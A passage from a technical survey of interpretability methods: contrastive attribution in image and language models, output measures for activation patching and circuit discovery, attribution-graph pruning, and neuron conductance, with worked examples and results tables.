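Rao and colleagues also found a flaw in the game. If a grid contains two breeds of dog, features of one dog can raise the logit for the other breed, so a heatmap that highlights both may accurately explain that logit. Their stricter test, DiFull, gives each photograph its own classification head and cuts every connection from the other photographs. Any credit outside the right cell must then be a mistake. They also put the same class in two opposite corners to catch methods that highlight whatever resembles the target class. Some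 methods gave credit to a dog that could not have affected the output.

Sixt and colleagues introduced the random-logit test in 2020. It measures how much the heatmap changes when the explained logit is replaced with that of another class, chosen at random, and it needs no grids. In a comparison of this kind by Walter and colleagues, guided backpropagation produced almost identical maps for "coffee mug" and "beer glass". Similar maps could be legitimate there because the two classes have so much in common. That justification is less plausible for their picture of a zebra and a bison. When they removed the area that guided backpropagation had highlighted for "bison", the probability of "zebra" fell from 1.00 to 0.00, so the map for "bison" must have covered much of what the network used to recognize the zebra.

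### Making the classes compete

One remedy is to subtract the map of another class. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) constructs a virtual class and subtracts its map, which cancels the parts the two maps share. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) argues that this reduces the relevance of all classes indiscriminately. Its own method removes from the map objects of other classes that are in the picture, such as the animals next to a zebra.

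Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, compare all the classes at once. They had noticed that when a digit classifier was given a handwritten 3, gradient times input produced a recognizable 3 for every logit, including those for 5 and 7. Their method computes such a map for every class, then keeps a pixel's score for the chosen class only if it is positive and no other class has a higher score there, or negative and no other class has a lower one. It sets all other pixels to zero.

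Explaining why a network gave one answer rather than another requires scores that are comparable across classes. In a ReLU network with no constant terms, multiplying the input by $\lambda$ multiplies every logit by $\lambda$. Therefore $x \cdot \nabla z_c = z_c$, so the gradient-times-input scores for each class add up to its logit. Gupta and Arora found that in VGG-19, which has constant terms, the sum was still roughly linear in the logit.

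The "sanity checks" in Gupta and Arora's title replace a network's trained weights with random ones and test whether the heatmap changes. Many methods fail because they multiply the gradient by the picture, so the picture's outlines remain visible even if the gradient is noise. When $k$ classes compete for each pixel, a pixel survives random gradients with probability only $1/k$, and the map for VGG-19 went almost blank when they reset any layer. This is an improvement, but by the same argument, competition would thin out nearly any map when the gradients are random. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that the pixels left in a trained network's map are the right ones.

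Walter and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing rule with a softmax across classes. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a set $K$ of classes and compute a heatmap $H_c$ for each with any gradient-based method.
2. At each pixel, compute the share of class $c$, $M_c = e^{H_c/t} / \sum_{k \in K} e^{H_k/t}$, with $t = 0.1$ to sharpen the differences.
3. Multiply $H_c$ by $M_c$, and set the pixel to zero unless $M_c$ exceeds an equal share, $1/|K|$, by more than 0.01.

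This can keep a pixel that supports two similar classes, while subtraction would remove it. On the grids, the score rose from 0.35 to 0.89 for guided backpropagation, from 0.72 to 0.91 for Grad-CAM and from 0.42 to 0.58 for Integrated Gradients. But $K$ consisted of the classes in the grid, and a user with an ordinary photograph may not know which classes it contains. On everyday scenes from the MS-COCO collection, the share of credit on the right object rose by an average of 0.04, compared with 0.24 on the grids.

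They also blurred pictures, restored the highest-scoring pixels first and measured how quickly the prediction recovered. Competition improved the scores slightly for ResNet50 and left them unchanged or lowered them for a vision transformer. Walter and colleagues suggest that this test rewards maps that cover the whole object, whereas their own maps may mark only part of it, such as the handle of a cup. The picture of the zebra and the bison supports them. Removing the area the new map highlighted for "bison" left the probability of "zebra" at 0.97, while removing the area for "zebra" reduced it to 0.01.

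*Hidden in Plain Sight*, a revised version of the paper, appeared in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. In it, Walter and colleagues say that using logits as targets is a main cause of unspecific heatmaps. They extended the tests to 18 attribution methods and 7 network architectures and found improvements of up to a factor of two.

Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, returned to plain subtraction and proved what it achieves. They start from HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM whose cell scores $A_k$ add up exactly to the logit of class $k$ in networks with a suitable last layer. Adding the same pattern $M$ to the maps of all classes leaves the prediction unchanged, just as a shift common to all logits does. In the difference $C_{(k,k')} = A_k - A_{k'}$, which they call a ContrastiveCAM, $M$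 cancels. The contrasts also determine the probability of class $k$:

$$p_k = \frac{1}{\sum_{k'} \exp\big(-\sum_{i,j} (C_{(k,k')})_{ij}\big)}.$$

A cell that is zero in all the contrasts for class $k$ has no influence on the probability of that class. This guarantee applies to cells of the last convolutional layer. Each of these cells combines information from a large part of the picture, so the background can still affect the probability through a cell that lies on the object.

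Setpal and Liu also trained networks with a penalty on contrast scores outside the object. On a hard set of dog pictures with unfamiliar backgrounds, the background's share of the credit fell from 45% to 15%, and accuracy rose from 81.5% to 87.5%. On ImageNet pictures with replaced backgrounds, the share fell from 32% to 15%, but accuracy rose by only one point, and accuracy on ordinary pictures dropped by one point. The maps evidently measure something that affects the networks' behavior, though the effect on ImageNet accuracy was small.

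An invented example shows how the rules differ. Suppose that a photograph of a zebra has three patches, and that some attribution method has scored each patch for three classes:

| | Stripes | Legs | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "zebra" | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Score for "horse" | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Score for "truck" | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| "Zebra" minus "horse" | 0.90 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| "Zebra" minus the average class | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0 |
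| Only the highest class keeps a patch | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax across classes | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0 |

All four rules remove all or nearly all of the credit for the grass. They differ on the legs, which separate a zebra from a truck but not from a horse. The softmax keeps some credit for the legs, and so does subtracting the average, as Setpal and Liu do in a summary version of their maps, because both depend on the truck's score as well as the horse's.

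### Why this word and not that one

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and most evidence for one of them also supports many others. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example of GPT-2 continuing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Gradient times input tends to give the most credit to the last word, "from". This is reasonable because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would fit equally well. When the explanation is of why the model chose "barking" rather than "crying", "dog" becomes important. When the alternative is "walking", "stop" becomes important instead.

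Yin and Neubig adapted three methods to contrasts. Two of them take the gradient of the difference between the outputs for the answer and the foil. The third erases one input token at a time. If $q(a \mid x)$ is the model's output for token $a$ and $x_{\neg i}$ is the text without token $i$, the score is

$$S_i = \big[q(a \mid x) - q(a \mid x_{\neg i})\big] - \big[q(b \mid x) - q(b \mid x_{\neg i})\big].$$

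The first tests of the methods were on grammar, where the relevant word is known in advance. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" requires "themselves" rather than "herself". In both GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive explanations generally ranked such words higher than ordinary explanations did. Ordinary explanations did not always beat random scores. The advantage of contrastive explanations was usually larger when the deciding word was further from the prediction.

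In the second test, a user study, ten graduate students in machine learning saw a text and two easily confused words, and guessed which word GPT-2 had rated more likely. The model's choice was correct in half of the 4,000 trials, so the students could not reliably guess it from their knowledge of English alone.

| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Correct guesses when GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
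|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Adding the foil raised the students' accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points with either method. Yin and Neubig report the difference as statistically significant, but it is small for a task so well suited to contrasts, in which the students chose between two words. When GPT-2 was wrong, their accuracy was close to chance even with the best explanations. For erasure, the foil improved the students' opinion of how useful the explanations were far more than it improved their accuracy.

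A good foil does not make up for a poor attribution method. In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-2 Small the text "A report about the Impressionists". The model gave "has" a probability of 2.2% and "have" 0.1%, a logit difference of 3.1. The verb should agree with "report", although the plural "Impressionists" is closer. A transformer's layers add their outputs together, so a logit is a sum of contributions from all layers. Ferrando and colleagues trace each contribution back to the input tokens, accounting for how earlier layers mixed information from different tokens, and subtract the result for "have" from the result for "has".

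Their method gave the credit to "report". Gradient norm, gradient times input and erasure, all applied to the same contrast, did not, and also disagreed with one another. On several sets of grammar tests, too, Ferrando and colleagues' method agreed better with the known evidence. The example also shows how narrow a contrast can be. "Has" and "have" together account for 2.3% of the probability, so the explanation covers the agreement of the verb and leaves open which word the model was most likely to produce. (Research on circuits uses the same kind of logit difference to measure the effect of changes inside a model.)

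### When the foil makes little difference

In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) measured how much contrastive and ordinary explanations differ in text classification. They trained three sizes each of RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5 to identify one of five medical occupations from a short biography, or one of eight classes of animal from the beginning of a Wikipedia article. They then explained the winning class's logit alone and the difference between that logit and the logit of another class, the foil, and compared how the two explanations ranked the words.

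| Model | Rank correlation, occupations | Rank correlation, animals |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.88 to 0.93 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| GPT-2 | 0.74 to 0.78 | 0.70 to 0.86 |
| T5 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 0.54 to 0.79 |

For RoBERTa on movie reviews with two possible labels, the correlation between explanations of one logit and explanations of the difference between the two logits was above 0.99. This would be expected if training makes the logits equal and opposite, since the difference is then twice the logit. With more classes, the two explanations were more alike when the model was more certain, which makes sense if the foil's logit is small and there is little evidence for the foil to subtract.

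Eberle and colleagues also asked people to mark the words in 100 biographies that explained the person's occupation. Some explained why the person was, say, a surgeon, and others why the person was a surgeon rather than a physician. People marked eight words on average for the first question and four for the second. In one biography, they marked "medical degree" for the first question but not for the second. But people who answered different questions agreed on the words about as much as people who answered the same one, and the models' contrastive explanations matched human answers no better than their ordinary explanations did. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain things contrastively.

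Their results are compatible with Yin and Neubig's, because a person may explain a label without thinking of a foil and still find a foil helpful for predicting a model's choice. The number of possible answers also matters. "From" supports thousands of possible next tokens, but few words support all five occupations equally. T5, which had the lowest correlations, generates its label as text, so it chooses from an entire vocabulary. The top-ranked word can also change even when the rank correlation over all the words is high. In a nurse's biography, the most important word for the large RoBERTa model changed from "worked" to "abortion" when the explanation became contrastive.

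### Choosing a foil

Sometimes the situation determines the foil, as when a doctor has to decide between two diseases or a user expected a different answer. The explanation then applies only to that pair. An input word can push a model strongly toward "barking" over "crying" and even more strongly toward "howling", but contrasting "barking" with "crying" would not show the effect on "howling".

If there is no natural foil, the runner-up is an obvious candidate because its score is closest to the winner's. In a language model, though, the runner-up may be a synonym or the same word with a capital letter, and the contrast would explain a detail of style. Walter and colleagues suggest comparing several of the most probable classes, together with the least probable one. They also try comparing only the most and least probable classes, which shows what pushes the network toward one or the other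 but may miss what decided between classes with similar probabilities.

The log-odds used for the passenger car avoid having to pick one rival. They can be written in terms of the contrasts with all of them:

$$\log\frac{p_a}{1-p_a} = -\log \sum_{k \neq a} e^{-(z_a - z_k)}.$$

This is a soft version of the minimum, so the closest rival counts most. If the answer leads one rival by 2 and another by 6, the log-odds are 1.98. The gradient is an average of the contrasts' gradients:

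$$\nabla \log\frac{p_a}{1-p_a} = \sum_{k \neq a} \frac{p_k}{1-p_a}\,\big(\nabla z_a - \nabla z_k\big).$$

In the gradient of the log-odds, the weights on the other classes add up to one however confident the network is. The gradient of the log-probability is the same expression multiplied by $1 - p_a$, so it shrinks toward zero as $p_a$ approaches one. The two gradients therefore rank features identically at any single input. Because the log-odds gradient doesn't shrink in this way, the log-odds are a good default for explaining why the network gave this answer rather than any other.

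A single score for all rivals can still blend several decisions, such as the choice of a verb, its form and its meaning. Yin and Neubig separated these decisions by grouping foils whose contrastive explanations were similar. They used frequent words as answers and computed explanations against 10,000 foils in 500 sentences per answer. For the answer "he", one group contained "she", "her", "herself" and "hers", and names such as "Veronica" often helped the model choose the right gender. For singular nouns, some groups consisted of plural nouns. One foil from each group would give a short list of contrasts, each about a different decision. Some groups are less coherent, such as one for "five" that contained "the", "to", "in" and a quotation mark.

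## Output measures in the search for circuits

Research on circuits divides the credit for an output among components inside the network, rather than among words or pixels as in the contrasts above. A circuit is a small set of components that together produce some behavior, such as ending a sentence with the right name. To find one, researchers change components one at a time and watch the output, so they first need a number that measures the output. This number is the target, and choosing a different one can change which components are included in the circuit.

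### Copying an activation from one run into another

The standard tool is activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain it with two prompts. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model should continue with "Paris". The corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". Patching then takes three runs:

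1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved in the first run.

If "Paris" becomes more likely in the third run, the component carries information that affects the answer. Repeating the last step for every component shows which ones are important. Patching gives a component a value from a real prompt, whereas ablation sets it to zero, a value it may never take in normal use.

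Some researchers corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the key words instead of swapping them for other words. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping where possible, because the model wasn't trained on such noise and its components may stop working normally.

Like ablation, patching needs a separate run for each component. Attribution patching replaces the runs with a slope. If $m$ is the output measure, $a^*$ a component's activation in the corrupted run and $a^{\text{cl}}$ its saved clean value, then

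$$m(a^{\text{cl}}) - m(a^*) \approx (a^{\text{cl}} - a^*) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a^*}.$$

This is gradient times input with the corrupted run as the baseline, so it is just as fast and can fail in the same ways. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes such estimates as faster but of lower quality than real interventions. One can also start from the clean run and estimate the effect of inserting corrupted values, using the slope from the clean run.

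### Three measures on one set of sentences

"When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" should end with "Mary", the indirect object. Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes such sentences. Their circuit consists of attention heads, including three "name movers" that copy the right name to the output. Two others, the "negative name movers", do the opposite and make the model worse at the task.

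Zhang and Nanda tried to find these heads again by patching, using 500 sentences and three output measures. In the formulas, cl, $*$ and pt stand for the clean, corrupted and patched runs.

- **Probability:** the gain in the probability of the right name, $p_{\text{pt}}(\text{Mary}) - p_*(\text{Mary})$.
- **Logit difference:** the gain in $\text{LD} = z_{\text{Mary}} - z_{\text{John}}$, divided by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. A score of 1 means that the patch restored the whole difference, and 0 means that it restored nothing.
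- **KL divergence:** the reduction in the distance from the clean output, $D(P_{\text{cl}} \| P_*) - D(P_{\text{cl}} \| P_{\text{pt}})$. Here $D(P \| Q) = \sum_k P_k \log (P_k / Q_k)$, which covers every token in the vocabulary and is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

A head counted as found if its effect lay at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero. The name movers are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and the negative name movers are 10.7 and 11.10.

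| Change to the prompt | Measure | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" becomes "Mary" | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Second "John" becomes "Mary" | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Second "John" becomes "Mary" | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| New names in the first clause | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
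| New names in the first clause | Probability | 9.9 | none |
| New names in the first clause | KL divergence | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | none |

The choice of words to change had the largest effect, because patching can only trace information that differs between the two prompts. The measure also mattered, since only the logit difference found both harmful heads in both experiments.

Probability misses harmful heads because it cannot fall below zero. In the first experiment, corruption had already reduced the average probability of the right name to 0.03. The threshold for detecting a harmful head was −0.027, so a head had to remove almost all the remaining probability to count, and head 11.10 scored only −0.022. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005 and the measure missed both harmful heads. The logit difference still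 detected them because it has no lower limit.

This argument does not apply to KL divergence, which has no such floor but still missed both heads in the second experiment. Using a measure other than probability therefore does not guarantee finding the components that hurt performance.

Zhang and Nanda also favor the logit difference because it cancels the effect of any head that raises the logits of all names equally. Such a head would raise the probability of "Mary" without helping the model choose between Mary and John. Whether canceling its effect is an advantage depends on the question, because the same head might be the main reason that the model names a person at all.

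The measure can also change where a model appears to store facts. Meng and colleagues had proposed in 2022 that language models retrieve a fact about a subject mainly at the last token of the subject's name. Zhang and Nanda tested this on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts, patching the feed-forward parts of five neighboring layers at a time. They divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total effect at the middle ones:

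| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With swapped subjects, the last token appears more than four times as important as the middle tokens when measured by probability, but about equally important when measured by logit difference. With noise, the middle tokens even appear more important than the last one by logit difference. The evidence that the last token has a special role is much weaker under logit difference than under probability.

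A measure can also exaggerate differences between layers. Earlier research on arithmetic had divided the change in the right answer's probability by that answer's probability in the corrupted run. Zhang and Nanda reproduced the very sharp peaks that this research reported at certain layers and found that the division largely caused them. The probability in the corrupted run was usually tiny, so dividing by it magnified every difference.

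These experiments are from 2023 and used models with at most six billion parameters. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, still uses the logit difference, but it separates two goals that the earlier comparison did not. One of its scores rewards circuits that do the task as well as possible, so including harmful heads only lowers it. The other rewards circuits that match the full model's performance, which may require including the harmful heads, since a circuit without them can do better than the full model. The most successful methods on MIB were gradient-based attribution and methods that learn which parts of the network to keep. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues had proposed a method of the second kind in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* because they considered earlier methods either too slow or too inaccurate.

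### Why the slope of the KL divergence is zero

KL divergence looks like a natural target for attribution patching, because it takes the whole output into account and needs no foil. But if the slope comes from the clean run, every component gets a score of exactly zero. Let $a$ be a component's activation and $p_k$ the probability of token $k$, which depends on $a$. Then

$$\nabla_a D(P_{\text{cl}} \| P) = \sum_k \big(p_k - p_k^{\text{cl}}\big)\, \nabla_a z_k.$$

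Before any patch, $p_k = p_k^{\text{cl}}$ for every token, so all the brackets are zero. The divergence is at its minimum there, and a smooth function is flat at its minimum.

Suppose a model can only answer "Mary" or "John" and that the logit difference is 2. One head contributes +1 to it and another contributes −1.

| Head removed | Real change in logit difference | Estimated from slope | Real KL divergence | Estimated from slope |
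|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one that helps | −1 | −1 | 0.067 | 0 |
| The one that hurts | +1 | +1 | 0.041 | 0 |

The slope gives the right answer for the logit difference but none for the KL divergence. Even the actual KL divergences don't show which head was helping, because removing either head moves the output away from the clean one and makes the divergence positive.

The simplest way around the zero slope is to use the logit difference. Another is to take the slope from the corrupted run, where the output differs from the clean one and the brackets are generally not zero. A third is to average slopes along a path between the two runs, as Integrated Gradients does, since only the clean end of the path is flat. The problem does not affect Zhang and Nanda's results for KL divergence, because they measured the effects of real patches.

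### From important heads to a graph

Patching identifies components that matter but doesn't explain how they work together, and a single attention head may do many unrelated jobs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore breaks the computation into smaller pieces and draws the connections between them in an attribution graph, which covers one model's answer to one prompt.

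Ameisen and colleagues first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward layers from their inputs. Each of its latents, which they call features, reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.

For a given prompt, they replace the feed-forward layers with these features and add back whatever the features don't reproduce. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information flows from each token to the others, and the scaling factors that normalize the activations. The modified model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, and the direct effect of one feature on the next is linear.

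The graph has four kinds of nodes: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors that were added back and the possible next tokens. An edge from node $s$ to node $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its total input, before the threshold that decides whether it becomes active. Every feature therefore has both roles, receiving credit for later nodes and serving as a target whose own input the graph divides among earlier ones.

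The target of the graph as a whole is the set of output nodes. By default, Ameisen and colleagues add output nodes for the most likely next tokens until the probabilities add up to 95% or there are ten tokens. In the cases they studied, fewer than three tokens were usually enough.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning before anyone can read it. The procedure ranks nodes by their influence on the output nodes:

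1. Replace every edge weight with its absolute value, and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix $\hat A$, with a row for each target and a column for each source.
2. Add up the influence along paths of every length: $B = \hat A + \hat A^2 + \hat A^3 + \dots = (I - \hat A)^{-1} - I$.
3. Weight each output token $o$ by its probability $p_o$, so that the influence of node $s$ is $\sum_o p_o B_{os}$.
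4. Keep the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the total, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains.

Pruning typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are arbitrary and chose them to keep the graphs readable without losing important paths.

To check the ranking of features by influence, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the KL divergence between the new and original outputs. Influence predicted this effect better than the strength of a feature's direct connection to the output did, and activation alone was the weakest of the three predictors. But influence uses absolute values, and the KL divergence is positive whether a feature was helping or hurting, so the check supports the graph's selection of features without testing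 whether the graph gets the direction of their effects right. To test direction, they reversed the activations of groups of features in individual cases and compared the results with the graph.

### What pruning toward the next token removes

Because the procedure uses absolute values, it can keep features that lower the answer's logit, unlike the probability measure that missed the harmful heads. It removes anything with little influence on the chosen output nodes, even if it matters for something else the model does. The features that Palit and colleagues found only in their toxicity trace had no effect on the predicted tokens, so a graph pruned toward the next token would probably omit many of them. It would also omit features that matter only for words later in the reply.

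Features that support a rival answer can also drop out of the circuit. If the model gives its answer a probability above 95%, that answer's token is the only output node, so a feature that affects only a rival answer has no path to the output.

Even before pruning, the graph can omit relevant features, because it contains only active ones and an answer can depend on a feature that stayed inactive. Ameisen and colleagues mention "can't answer" features, which a model suppresses when it recognizes a name. An explanation of why the model invented an answer instead of declining to answer would need to include what kept those features inactive.

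The frozen attention patterns also limit what the graph can explain. For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active on the correct option, but it did not show how the model had identified that option, because the model did this through attention. Choosing a different output node would not have helped. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring the insides of language models, offers graphs that also trace the attention computation.

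### Tracing from a chosen logit or direction

*circuit-tracer* is an open-source library that builds attribution graphs for models such as Gemma-2-2B. It uses the same default output nodes, and Hanna and colleagues mention the difference between two logits as an alternative. According to Decode Research's *Releases*, users of version 0.4.0, from February 2026, can now also target any tokens they name or any vector of the same length as the model's activations.

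The vector option works because a language model computes each logit as a dot product. If $h$ is the final vector of activations, after normalization, and $u_k$ is the vector that belongs to token $k$, its unembedding vector, then $z_k = u_k \cdot h$ (apart from any constant term). Therefore

$$z_a - z_b = (u_a - u_b) \cdot h,$$

and tracing from the vector $u_a - u_b$ explains the contrast between the two tokens.

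A prompt from Ameisen and colleagues shows why this could matter. An 18-layer model completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", at 65% confidence. The graph had two main paths. One ran from "plays" and "sport" to features that raise the logits of basketball, football and other sports. The other ran from "Michael Jordan" to basketball features, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football".

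The following numbers are invented, but they have the same pattern. Three features contribute directly to the two logits, and the last two rows follow from adding up the columns and applying softmax to these two tokens alone:

| | "Basketball" | "Football" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say a sport | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Basketball | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| American football | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 3 |
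| Probability | 0.953 | 0.047 | – |

With the pruning rule, the features get these shares of the influence:

| Target | Say a sport | Basketball | American football |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Basketball" logit | 57% | 43% | 0% |
| Both logits, weighted by probability | 58% | 42% | 1% |
| "Basketball" minus "football" | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The default settings would produce the first row, since "basketball" alone has more than 95% of the probability. Adding "football" as a second output node hardly changes the shares, because "football" is unlikely and so has little weight, and because the two logits remain separate nodes, so the effects of the "say a sport" feature never cancel. If the target is instead the difference between the two logits, the subtraction comes before the absolute values are taken. The "say a sport" feature then drops out, along with any earlier features that matter only through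 it, and the feature for American football appears.

The first graph is still better for explaining why the model named a sport at all. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed either the "sport" features or the "Michael Jordan" features in the real model, the logit of "basketball" changed considerably.

A model may also spread its probability over so many tokens that the default target becomes a mixture. Hanna and colleagues traced how Gemma-2-2B completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and found features for Texas between Dallas and the answer. For a reworded prompt, "Austin" had a probability of 44%, and the next most likely tokens, "not", "the", "Texas" and "Fort", each had between 4% and 8%. Even the ten most likely tokens could not total 95%, so the default graph would have ten output nodes, and part of it would explain why "not" and "the" were possible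 continuations.

A contrast between two answers can isolate one step of the reasoning instead. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, suppressed two groups of features on the Dallas prompt. Without the "capital" features the model answered "Texas", and without the "Texas" features it answered "Albany", the capital of New York. A graph for "Austin" minus "Texas" should therefore attribute most of the difference to the "capital" features, and a graph for "Austin" minus "Albany" to the "Texas" features. Interventions like Lin's can check such a graph, as long as they measure the difference the graph explains.

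The vector could also be a direction that represents a trait such as toxicity, rather than one derived from tokens. The graph would then show which features move the activations along that direction. But the vector replaces an unembedding vector, so it applies at the end of the network, where a direction that tracks toxicity in a middle layer may mean something else.

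## Hidden units as the thing explained

Circuit research gives hidden units credit for an output, but a unit's own value can also be the target, with the credit going to parts of the input or, in some methods, to training examples. Someone who asks what a unit does may mean what drives it or what effect it has, and the two answers can differ a lot even in a tiny network. Let

$$h = 3a + b, \qquad \text{output} = 0.1h + 2b,$$

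with both inputs equal to 1. The unit $h$ is then 4 and the output is 2.4. Input $a$ supplies 3 of the unit's 4, so $h$ is mainly a detector of $a$. But substituting for $h$ gives an output of $0.3a + 2.1b$, so $b$ supplies 2.1 of the output and $a$ only 0.3. The unit itself supplies 0.4, a sixth of the total. Anyone who labeled $h$ from what activates it, and then assumed that the output depends on the same thing, would pick the wrong input.

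### Credit that passes through a unit

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, joined the two links in a measure called conductance. They start from Integrated Gradients, with its line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. By the chain rule, each slope of the output $F$ along that line is a sum over the units of any hidden layer. Keeping only the term for unit $y$ gives the conductance of $y$ for input $i$:

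$$\text{Cond}_i^y(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The first slope measures how much the unit affects the output, and the second measures how much the input affects the unit. Summing the conductances for all inputs gives the unit's total conductance. In the example, $h$ has a conductance of $0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$ for $a$ and $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$ for $b$, so its total is 0.4. If we treat the direct connection from $b$ as a second unit in the same layer, that unit has a conductance of 2, and the two add up to 2.4. The total conductances of the units in a layer always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.

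Researchers had been ranking units by activation, by gradient times activation, or by internal influence, which is Dhamdhere and colleagues' name for the measure of Leino and colleagues averaged along the same line. Each of these can give a wrong result in a network with a single input $x$ and a single hidden unit $y$. The input affects the output only through $y$, so with a baseline of zero, $y$'s share should equal the output.

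| Network | $x$ | Output | Activation | Gradient × activation | Internal influence | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y = x$, output $-y$ | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| $y = 2x$, output $\min(y, 1)$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $y = x$, output $\max(y - 1, 0)$ | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| $y = -x$, output $y$ | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Activation has the wrong sign in the first row, since a ReLU unit's activation is never negative, even when the unit lowers the output. Gradient times activation assigns zero to a unit whose effect has leveled off (second row) and far too much to one that has only just begun to affect the output (third row). Internal influence has the wrong sign in the last row if it is read as a share of the output. But the output does rise with $y$ there, and Leino and colleagues set out to measure sensitivity rather than to divide up the output.

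Dhamdhere and colleagues compared the measures on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, using the logit of the predicted class as the target. On 100 photographs, they checked how well each measure agreed with the drop in the logit when they removed one filter, or feature map. They also picked the filters with the highest scores for each of five classes and trained a simple classifier to distinguish the classes using only those filters. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The accuracies are averages over four sets of classes.

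| Measure | Correlation with ablation | Accuracy, 5 filters | Accuracy, 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 46.5% | 60.5% |
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 56.9% | 84.4% |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 68.9% | 87.8% |

Gradient times activation agreed best with ablation, as expected, since it estimates the effect of ablation. Conductance did best at finding filters typical of a class. Removing an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters, out of 5,484, changed the predicted label, while removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed it for only 5 of the 100 photographs.

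Completeness alone does not make explanations better. In *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, Grabska-Barwińska (2020) removed the constant terms from ResNet-50 and retrained it, so that gradient times activation added up exactly to the class logit at every layer. The signs of the scores became more accurate, but the maps of important regions hardly improved.

### Active units that don't matter to the answer

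Leino and colleagues tested the difference between activity and importance by discarding most of a layer and checking whether what remained could still recognize a class. They used the first fully connected layer of VGG16, which has 4,096 units. For each class, they ranked the units by their average influence on the class's output, kept some of those with the most positive and the most negative influence, and set the rest to zero. They call the result a class expert. For comparison, they built other experts from the units with the highest average activation on pictures of the class. The table gives the share of each class's pictures that each version recognized:

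| Class | Full network | Units chosen by influence | Units chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

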